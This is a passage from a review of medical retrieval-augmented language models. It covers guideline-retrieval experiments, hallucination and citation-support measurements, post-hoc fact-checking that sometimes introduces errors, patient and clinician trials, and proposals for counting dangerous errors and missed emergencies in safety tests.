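Vollmer and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this claim, using the German guideline on oral cavity cancer. They wrote 50 questions, of which 22 asked for facts, 17 for the strength of a recommendation, 6 for a clinical decision and 5 for advice on a described patient. Two reviewers took the reference answers from the guideline.

Five models answered each question with and without passages from the guideline. The search combined BM25 and embedding results by reciprocal rank fusion, reranked the top 20 passages and gave the model five of them. Both conditions used the same instructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the passages better than studies that also changed the instructions.

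Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no models in the test, scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. It received the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the name of the model that wrote the response or whether that model had the guideline. It also flagged hallucinations, defined as claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that included fabricated details.

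| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Gain significant | Answers with a hallucination | Grounded citations with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | no | 26% → 2% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | yes | 36% → 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | yes | 64% → 4% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | yes | 58% → 6% | 59% |
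| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | no | 28% → 4% | 89% |

Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80), and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% (106 of 250) to 4% (10 of 250). All five models hallucinated much less, but only the three weaker ones gained significantly in accuracy. The two stronger ones gained about a third of a point each, with confidence intervals that just included zero.

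The small gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 may be specific to these questions. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, all five models improved significantly, DeepSeek by 1.24 points and GPT-5 by 0.64. On 20 questions from another German guideline, about a form of jaw necrosis, the average gain was 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%. Retrieval from these guidelines apparently helped even strong models more than retrieval from textbooks did in the exam studies.

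Vollmer and colleagues also tested oracle retrieval by giving DeepSeek the correct guideline section for each question. It scored 4.96 with no hallucinations, compared with 4.44 when it used the search. So one model could use the right section almost perfectly, at least when the reference answers came from that section.

The search had a recall of 92%, meaning its five passages included 92% of the right references. If this means that it missed the right section for four of the 50 questions, those misses can't explain the whole difference between 4.44 and 4.96. The difference is 26 points over 50 questions, and four answers scored from 1 to 5 can lose at most 16. DeepSeek must have lost the rest on questions where it had the right section, perhaps because the other passages distracted it or because the search returned only part of what the model needed.

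### Why the size of the improvement is uncertain

Vollmer and colleagues had planned to rely on three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery, who would score the answers without knowing which ones used retrieval. A program removed the citations so that they would not reveal this. The researchers then asked the experts to guess whether each answer had used the guideline, and 98.5% of the 1,498 guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

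Length probably helped the experts tell which answers used the guideline. Answers averaged 264 words with the guideline and 484 without it, and the guideline answer was longer in only 4% of pairs. Experts might also have recognized the guideline's content. An expert who could identify these answers and expected the guideline to help could have scored them more generously.

The experts' standards also changed during the study. They gave a version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded 3.80 in a first round and 4.78 when they rescored it later. That rise of 0.98 is larger than the effect of retrieval, which was 0.61 in the experts' scores and 0.64 in the automated judge's.

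For this reason, Vollmer and colleagues give more weight to the automated judge than to the experts, and more still to measurements a program made from the search logs. The judge's scores agreed closely with the experts', but this doesn't show that the judge was unbiased. If the experts favored retrieval answers, a judge with the same bias would also agree with them. The judge may also have recognized the style of a guideline answer, and nobody tested whether it could.

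The retrieval answers were shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result. The share of answers containing hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%. Shorter answers give a model fewer chances to make a false claim, but if hallucinations had stayed equally common per word, cutting the average length from 484 to 264 words would have lowered the share only to about 26%. The fall remained significant when the researchers adjusted for length.

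A more serious problem is that the guideline supplied both the retrieved passages and the reference answers. A model without the guideline might give sound advice from an American guideline or a more recent trial and lose points for contradicting the German text. Models were also told to give recommendation grades "where possible", so a model without the guideline had to recall the grade, leave it out or make one up. Some of the 42% may therefore be wrong grades rather than dangerous advice. The result is strong evidence that models stop contradicting a guideline when given passages from it, which is useful to a hospital that wants its staff to follow that guideline. It is weaker evidence of how often models without the guideline would mislead a doctor.

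The citation results have a similar limit. A program counted a citation as grounded if it pointed to a place in the retrieved text, so a model that received no text had to score 0%. The rise from 0% to between 51% and 89% therefore does not measure how well the models cited sources without retrieval. The scores with retrieval are more informative, because they show that Mistral and Qwen failed to ground nearly half of their citations even with the guideline in the prompt.

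In the first round, the experts found hallucinations in 7.3% of the answers from GPT-5 with the guideline. Three of the four models without the guideline had lower rates (1.3% for Mistral, 4.0% for DeepSeek and 5.3% for Qwen), and GPT-OSS had a higher one (10.0%).

This may be partly because the experts counted invented citations as hallucinations. The guideline-equipped system cited the guideline in 89% of its answers, while Mistral cited a source in only 9%, so the former had far more chances to get a citation wrong. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the guideline-equipped system sometimes misread the retrieved text.

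Neither explanation accounts for Mistral's rate without the guideline, which was 1.3% according to the experts and 36% according to the judge. The experts' definition was at least as broad as the judge's, so they should have found at least as many hallucinations. In the second round, the experts flagged 16.5% of all answers and the judge 18.2%, which suggests that the experts had become stricter in what they counted as a hallucination. The direction of the judge's result is believable because the difference is so large and appears in all five models, but the rates of 42% and 4% depend heavily on who counts the hallucinations.

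### Stroke and carotid guidelines

An earlier German study used simpler scoring and found a similar benefit, but many errors remained. For *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025), Vach, Gliem and colleagues wrote 85 questions about two guidelines, one on carotid artery narrowing and one on emergency stroke treatment. They split the guidelines into 770 passages of at most 1,024 characters and used embedding search to give each model the top five.

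A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated an answer "inaccurate" if its faults might confuse a doctor but wouldn't lead to a harmful decision, and "wrong" if it contained false or potentially dangerous information, left out something critical or failed to address the question.

| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
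| GPT-4o-mini without retrieval | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B with retrieval | 56.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with retrieval | 64.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 70.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Only GPT-4o-mini answered the questions both with and without retrieval, so the study can't show how much retrieval helped the other models. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers nearly tripled and its share of wrong answers fell by half. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the drop in wrong answers alone was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vach and colleagues analyzed the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions, and a paired test might have found the drop significant.

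In this study, "wrong" answers include those that missed the point or left out something essential, as well as those with fabrications. The study therefore supports the claim that guideline retrieval prevents errors in general, but it doesn't measure fabrication separately. The neuroradiologist who rated the answers had also helped write the questions. Vach and colleagues don't report testing whether the raters could recognize the answers written without retrieval.

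One of the researchers traced the causes of the 50 wrong answers from the four retrieval systems. In 40 cases, the search had not supplied the necessary text. Some passages were about inserting a stent when the question was about surgery to clear the artery, and some tables became unreadable when the software converted them to text. In eight cases, the model misread a good passage, for example by confusing the age limits for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain. The other two wrong answers were to ambiguous questions.

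DeepSeek's near-perfect score with oracle retrieval suggests that better search could remove many such errors. In a separate test on 384 questions, BM25 found the right passage 82% of the time, compared with 75% for the embedding search that Vach and colleagues had used. But a language model had written each question from a single passage, probably reusing some of its words, which would favor BM25. Doctors' questions might match the guideline's wording less closely.

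### Checking an answer after the model has written it

Developers can add a step that checks the finished answer, in case the model makes a false claim despite having the right passage. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a system with such a step on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. It used 160 questions, of which 100 were patient vignettes based on published case reports and 60 were factual questions.

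The system first had GPT-5.4 answer from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into individual claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the system retrieved five passages, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the cycle repeated up to three times. The system used retrieval to check answers rather than to write them, so the results don't show how GPT-5.4 would have answered if it had read the guideline first.

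Masimov and colleagues ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, for 1,920 final answers. On the first pass, the checker marked claims as refuted 606 times. The researchers reviewed all of these by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the genuine hallucinations.

| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine hallucination | 284 | 47% |
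| Correct claim that the checker misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| Claim supported by a source outside the collection | 50 | 8% |
| Claim based on another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The 284 hallucinations were 59 distinct errors repeated across runs and search set-ups. Most were errors of detail rather than inventions. In 25 of the 59, the model gave a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose, and in 14 it misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited part of the guideline for something that wasn't there.

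After correction, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still had at least one genuine error that the checker flagged. Masimov and colleagues describe the change from 284 to 32 as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but this compares a count of claims with a count of answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the like-for-like reduction is from 284 to 49, or about 83%.

The 1.7% figure also excludes every error that the checker accepted as correct. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 in the whole experiment, which would be nearly one for every four answers. The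 estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 95 to 963, but even the lower figure is larger than the 49 errors behind the 1.7%.

### How correction adds errors

When a checker wrongly refutes a true claim, following its correction makes the answer worse. Suppose an answer correctly states the treatment threshold for patients with symptoms, but the search returns the threshold for patients without them. The checker flags the different numbers as a contradiction, and the rewriting model replaces the right number with the wrong one. On the next pass, the checker accepts the change because it matches the retrieved passage.

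Masimov and colleagues found this kind of damage. If each distinct claim counts once, the system fully corrected 38 of the 59 genuine hallucinations, but it turned 15 of the 75 correct claims that it had wrongly refuted into errors. The correction process introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers. The checker also still flagged 27 claims that had been correct from the start.

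The rewriting model made 17 of the 75 correct claims vaguer until the checker no longer flagged them. A vaguer statement may not be false, but it is less useful to a doctor who needs a specific threshold.

A stronger checker would solve only part of the problem. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the same claims and passages, it confirmed 82% of the genuine hallucinations, but it also agreed with 113 of the 235 mistaken refutations. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it may have made some of the same errors when checking them. Disagreement between the two models was still a useful warning. Among claims that the first checker had accepted, the internist found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and in 2 of 89 others.

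A single run of the system flagged at most 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Some of this increase may not reflect better checking, because GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer for each run and the checker could not flag an error that an answer didn't contain.

Correction did less damage in a study that started from retrieval-based answers. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, had GPT-4o answer questions using cancer guidelines, then split each answer into individual facts and searched again for evidence for each. On 40 real cases from a hospital tumor board (specialists who plan cancer treatment together), the process improved 50% of the answers and worsened 7.5%. On three sets of simpler questions, it improved 8% to 20% and worsened 0% to 8%.

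When the checks called a fact in the tumor-board answers false, they were right 85% of the time, compared with about 47% in the cardiology study. GPT-4o may be a better checker than GPT-4.1-mini, but the two studies also used different questions and definitions of an error. The checks found only a quarter of the hallucinations in the tumor-board answers. One medically trained scientist judged these cases under a doctor's supervision, so independent raters need to confirm the 50% figure.

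Vladika and colleagues compared their document check with self-refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, and the better method depended on the model. On a separate guideline benchmark, self-refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and the document check raised it by 1.1. For Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the document check added 4.4 points and self-refine added 0.8, probably because a small model has too little knowledge to find its own mistakes. The document check also links each fact to a guideline passage, but it uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

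### Whether a citation exists, supports the claim and fits the patient

A link to a guideline makes an answer look checkable, but readers need to know more than whether the link works. The cited source may exist without supporting the specific claim, or support the claim without being adequate for the user's situation. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) treats existence, support and adequacy as three separate questions.

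Systems that search a database now rarely cite sources that don't exist. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 4,863 citations from models that could search biomedical databases while answering open research questions, and only 0.7% didn't lead to a real record. Smaller models can do much worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, added invented references to answers based on retrieved passages.

A more common problem is a citation that exists but doesn't support the claim. In Jeong's test, about 15.9% of the existing citations had this problem, as judged by a language model. With a judge from a different model family, the share was 10.6%. In one example, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness and linked to a study of eye disease that doesn't mention a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model had named the correct trial in its text,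 but a reader who followed the link couldn't confirm either.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found serious weaknesses in models' references. Peng and Feng note that valid links in that study didn't guarantee that the sources fully supported the answer, even for models with retrieval.

Support is even weaker in Google's AI Overviews, a retrieval system that the public uses every day. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected the overviews shown above search results for about 3,500 health questions. They estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 21% made factual claims with no citation. In one overview, none of the cited pages contained the instruction given to a parent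 to keep a child awake after a bump on the head.

Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between the share of supported statements and the score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them (40% and 39% of the available points). Google's model may have answered mainly from what it learned in training, or the system may have searched for sources after writing the answer.

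This finding doesn't show that retrieval failed to help, because the researchers didn't compare the model with a version that lacked search. The program that judged support also disagreed with human readers on 19 of 100 statements, and such errors could hide a weak relationship. But readers can't assume that an answer is more likely to be correct because it has a citation. A citation helps them only if they can open the source, understand it and have time to check the answer against it.

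Even a statement that matches its source exactly may be wrong for the patient. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, asked about drugs to prevent blood clots after heart bypass surgery in a patient with no separate need for anticoagulants. In one case the search returned a genuine passage from the correct European guideline, but the passage covered patients who had received a stent and did need anticoagulants. An answer that repeated it would have a real citation supporting every word, but its advice would be meant for a different group of patients.

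Jung and colleagues put the same question to the system 100 times at each of several points in a simulated conversation. With no earlier exchanges, an automated judge found hallucinations in 5% of the answers. After ten exchanges on related topics the rate was 40%, and it stayed between 37% and 44% up to 50 exchanges. The search had gone off topic because it took the earlier conversation into account.

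These figures describe one question and one system, so they aren't a general rate for long conversations. The judge also counted a statement as a hallucination if the retrieved text didn't support it, whether or not it was true. Correct statements from the model's own knowledge could therefore be counted as hallucinations when the search returned the wrong passage.

Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the conversation separate from the search, so that the system looks up only the latest question. That would have worked for their test question, which described the operation and the patient in full. It would fail for a follow-up such as "How long should that continue?", which doesn't identify the drug or the patient.

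## What exam-style results can and cannot say about patients' safety

Licensing exam questions name the drug and describe the patient, but a patient in the middle of a conversation might just ask, "How long should that continue?" An exam score can show that a model knows a lot of medicine, but not whether it would notice that a question was missing important information.

### The case for exam tests

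A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, so researchers can rerun an exam-style test whenever they change the model, the corpus or the search method. This let Sultana and colleagues compare 20 retrieval set-ups with one model. Paying doctors to grade the roughly 25,000 answers would have cost far more.

The answer key also applies the same standard to every system, which human raters often fail to do. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated 150 answers from a maternal-health assistant that runs on phones without an internet connection. Their agreement about safety was close to zero, with an intraclass correlation of 0.04 (1 would be perfect agreement). One clinician marked more strictly than the other two. Almost all the scores were also high, which left little variation between answers for the clinicians to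 agree on.

Exams can also set a minimum standard. A model that picks the wrong antidote from four options would probably do no better when treating a patient without those options. A low score is a good reason to keep a system away from patients, unless the model lost marks through formatting. A high score is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because patients need it to do more than answer exam questions.

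### What an exam question supplies

The question about the mechanic with pesticide poisoning shows how much help a vignette gives, because it lists every important sign. A real patient might type only that he can't breathe properly. He probably wouldn't know that the size of his pupils mattered, so the model would have to ask.

LLM-AMT did much worse without the answer options, which suggests that the options help too. A fixed list also rules out some replies that might be safest in practice, such as asking for a blood test result or telling the patient to call an ambulance.

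An exam ends when the model answers, but a patient still has to understand the answer, decide whether to trust it and act on it. Even in the expert evaluation that took half of its questions from patients, medical experts judged the answers, so the evaluation didn't test how patients would interpret them. Similarly, OpenEvidence's score on cardiology board questions is weak evidence of what doctors do with its answers.

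### More correct answers and more dangerous errors

Exams also give every wrong answer the same weight. A system loses one mark for recommending the second-best hay fever tablet, and the same for sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Its accuracy can therefore rise while its advice becomes more dangerous.

In a hypothetical test, a system answers 1,000 questions with and without retrieval. Doctors class each error as dangerous if it could kill or seriously injure a patient, and as minor otherwise.

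| | Without retrieval | Corrected by retrieval | Introduced by retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | | | 840 |
| Minor errors | 180 | 95 | 40 | 125 |
| Dangerous errors | 20 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, a statistically significant gain (McNemar's statistic is 40²/160 = 10), but the number of dangerous errors rises by three quarters. This could happen if the corpus covered routine care well but contained little about patients for whom the routine treatment is unsafe.

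Whether adding retrieval is worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous error is than a minor one. If one dangerous error counts as much as w minor errors, retrieval changes the total harm from 180 + 20w to 125 + 35w. It increases total harm when w is greater than 55/15, or about 3.7, and the system with the lower score is then the better choice.

Researchers can grade severity directly. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team assessed 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions from patients. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama 3 70B, while the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. A count of all problems would therefore mostly reflect the less serious ones. The study compared chatbots, so it doesn't show whether retrieval makes unsafe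 answers more or less common.

### Accurate answers that mislead

Grading errors by severity could still miss misleading answers that contain no false statement. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that accurate answers with real sources can mislead patients by taking facts out of context, leaving out important sources or reinforcing a mistaken assumption in the question.

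The researchers' main evidence comes from 178 searches on Google's AI Overviews and on Perplexity. Some searches were about 13 diagnoses that many doctors dispute. When the researchers searched for a diagnosis by name, both services always mentioned the controversy. When they searched for its symptoms, Google's answers mentioned it only 56% of the time and Perplexity's 69%. A person who searches for the symptoms of a condition has probably assumed that the condition exists, and many of the answers didn't question that assumption. A test of knowledge would not have revealed the problem, because both services gave the missing information when the search was worded differently.

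Wong and colleagues also asked Google and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe and why it was dangerous. They compared the sources of the two answers using Jaccard similarity, the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If every answer cited ten pages, the two answers would share about three pages on Google and five on Perplexity. When the researchers asked about complications, only 4% to 5% of answers indicated how common they were, and 6% to 10% mentioned any benefits of the procedure.

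One search query was about whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer said that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from coming back. According to the cited page, the operation is no better at preventing cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer described patients' motives accurately, but a reader could easily conclude that removing both breasts would lower her own risk.

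Technical words can mislead in a similar way. Another answer reported a "significant increase" in undiagnosed diabetes where the source described a rise from 10.3% to 11.6%. The rise was statistically significant, but many readers would take the phrase to mean a large increase.

For future work, Wong and colleagues propose that developers design these systems to work out why someone is asking, what the source was meant to convey and how the reader is likely to interpret the reply. An answer about complications might then include their frequency and the benefits of the procedure. If a question is vague, the system might ask for clarification. It should also disclose when a source is an advertisement or comes from an advocacy group. The researchers did not test a system built this way.

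Wong and colleagues also discuss two objections. The first is that search services should give patients only links to trusted sites, with no generated answer. They accept that ordinary search is better than the current services, but point out that many patients struggle to combine information from several technical pages. The second is that people should get exactly what they ask for, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people searching for health information tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, and that good health literacy doesn't fully prevent this.

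The searches are convincing evidence that a small change in a query's wording can remove important context from the answer. They are weaker evidence that patients come away with false beliefs, because no patients read the answers. The study also didn't compare the answers with those of a model without retrieval or with an ordinary list of search results. On any search engine, asking why an operation is dangerous would probably bring up different pages from asking why it is safe. The percentages don't estimate how often everyday searches mislead people, since the researchers designed the queries to expose these faults and relied largely on GPT-4o to label the answers.

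### What people decided after using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what people decided after consulting a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants were asked to imagine having the symptoms, choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

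The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model then named at least one relevant condition and chose the right level of care, and how often it mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

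| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing care than the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

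Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem. In seven of these, the participant added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

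The models' answers also depended heavily on wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one. Scoring the choice of care doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was smaller. The participants were also not ill, and real fear or pain might change how people describe their symptoms.

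This study did not isolate the effect of retrieval. Command R+ searched the web before it answered, but no group used the same model without search, so any difference between its users and the others could come from the model itself. Still, the results suggest a limit to how much retrieval can help the public. If a patient leaves out a symptom, the search query will probably omit it too, and retrieving a better passage won't help a patient who ignores the advice.

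Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When GPT-4o played the user, it chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, more often than the human participants did, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

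### How often retrieval studies measure harm

Most studies of medical retrieval don't test whether the system could harm anyone. In the scoping review by Wu, 45 of 157 evaluations (29%) formally assessed safety. In about half of those, people or a language model scored answers for safety or risk. Only ten focused on specific clinical dangers, such as an unsafe drug or advice that underestimated the urgency of a problem.

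The review found that 49 studies used real patient data, but researchers can test a system on medical records without any patient using it. Only 17 studies went beyond offline tests to observe users or try the system in a working environment. These included two prospective clinical studies and three studies of systems in everyday use.

Small studies can also lead reviewers to claim more than the data show. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed 11 studies and concluded that retrieval improved usability without improving accuracy. Only one of the 11 used retrieval. Its 20 caregivers gave a GPT-4 system with retrieval an average usability score of 83.8, compared with 72.5 for ChatGPT-3.5 without it. The review reports no accuracy result for this study, so its conclusion about accuracy may reflect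 a lack of measurement. The systems also used different models, which could explain some or all of the difference in usability.

Okenla and colleagues' test of the maternal-health assistant is a better comparison because they kept the model the same. The assistant runs Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model and searches about 21,700 question-and-answer passages that clinicians have checked. The search found acceptable passages for 74 of the 150 test questions. The researchers generated answers to those 74 questions with and without the passages, and a language model compared the answers.

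| Effect of adding the passages | Answers |
|---|---|
| Better | 11 |
| About the same | 52 |
| Worse because of the passage | 4 |
| Rated lower in some way, cause unclear | 7 |

The average safety score rose by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% confidence interval −0.135 to +0.149). In one of the four worse answers, retrieval returned a passage on nutrition for a question about which medical records to keep, and the assistant gave dietary advice instead.

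One of the seven unclear cases shows a more worrying change. For a question about itching at night during pregnancy, which can be a sign of liver disease, the system retrieved a passage that correctly advised contacting a clinic promptly, but the assistant told the woman to mention the itching at her next visit. The researchers did not count this as harm from retrieval because the model had misapplied a correct passage. For the patient, the delay would matter more than irrelevant dietary advice.

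### Trials with patients and clinicians

Retrieval chatbots were tested with patients in two small trials. Busch, Kaibel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, randomly assigned 86 people waiting for a CT scan to learn about it from a chatbot or from a doctor. Both groups felt well informed, with average ratings of 8.8 and 8.9 out of 10. Patients who spoke to a doctor had fewer remaining worries, scoring 8.3 compared with 6.5 for the chatbot group (higher is better).

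Everyone in the chatbot group then also saw a doctor, as the law required. That conversation took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 195 seconds in the other group. The trial shows that a chatbot can save doctors some time, but it measured how well patients felt they understood the scan, not whether they could explain its risks correctly. A patient who had misunderstood an important warning could still have given the chatbot a high rating.

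Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, followed dialysis patients in South Korea for four weeks. One group used a chatbot that searched kidney guidelines, a second used the same chatbot with access to each patient's test results and medicines, and a third received standard care. The general chatbot recommended limiting bananas because they are high in potassium when asked whether a patient could eat them. The personalized chatbot requested the patient's latest potassium level before answering.

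The main measure was how much patients felt they needed more information, from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). Forty-two of the 45 patients completed the trial, 14 in each group.

| Need for information after four weeks | Personalized retrieval | General retrieval | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| About medicines | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| About diet | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.57 |

Patients with the personalized chatbot reported significantly less need for information than those with the general one. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from standard care, and the groups did not differ in knowledge or in how closely patients followed their treatment. Within each chatbot group, the mean and standard deviation for medicines are identical to those for diet. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between patients' answers to the two questions, but correlation alone would not make the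 figures identical. The result needs repeating in a larger trial.

A lower need for information also doesn't necessarily mean that patients are safer. They may ask for less because they have learned what they need, or because a wrong answer has reassured them. Neither trial had a group that used the same model without retrieval, so neither shows what retrieval contributed.

Two trials of doctors using GPT-4 on written cases show that access to a capable model doesn't always improve decisions. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised 50 doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores by 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. In the other trial, of 92 doctors, it raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points, but doctors spent about two minutes longer on each case. The review does not mention retrieval in either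 trial.

A much larger trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The system used written instructions and the patient's record, and the trial's methods don't mention a document search. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the advice and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

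The clinicians with access to the model wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial found no clear benefit to patients. Expert reviewers checked 1,000 pieces of advice that the system had marked as critical and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Few developers could run a trial that large for every new retrieval system, so they also need tests that detect dangerous behavior before it harms patients.

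### What a safety test should count

A safety test should report dangerous errors separately from minor ones, because an average score can hide them. Okenla and colleagues rejected any answer that any clinician had flagged for a critical error, whatever its average score. One of the 150 answers had an average above the pass mark but failed under this rule. A retrieval study could apply the same rule to answers generated with and without retrieved passages, then report how many critical errors retrieval corrected and how many it introduced.

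Emergencies need their own count:

missed emergencies = emergencies given advice that is not urgent enough / all emergencies tested

A small test can't show that a system rarely misses emergencies. The maternal-health questions include 20 emergencies, such as seizures and severe bleeding. A system that handled all 20 correctly could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 emergencies with no misses. The test should also describe each emergency in several ways, since the two similar messages about a brain hemorrhage got opposite advice. It should count unnecessary emergency referrals too, because a system that told everyone to go to hospital would never miss an emergency.

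Testing refusals requires a similar balance. The test should include questions that no one could answer safely without more information, such as the one about bananas, to check whether the system asks for what is missing. It should also include questions the system can answer, to catch needless refusals. Asking for more details can be dangerous in an emergency, so Okenla and colleagues require the system to advise seeking care before it asks any nonessential question.

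The last measure is what the user decides to do. A trial like that of Bean and colleagues could assign people to their usual sources, a model without retrieval, or the same model with retrieval, and compare the levels of care they choose. It would need to be larger than the original. If about 43% of choices were correct without retrieval and retrieval raised that by 5 percentage points, each group would need roughly 1,500 responses for an 80% chance of a significant result. Reading the conversations would help show whether a wrong decision began with an unmentioned symptom, a poor retrieved passage, or good advice that the person didn't follow.
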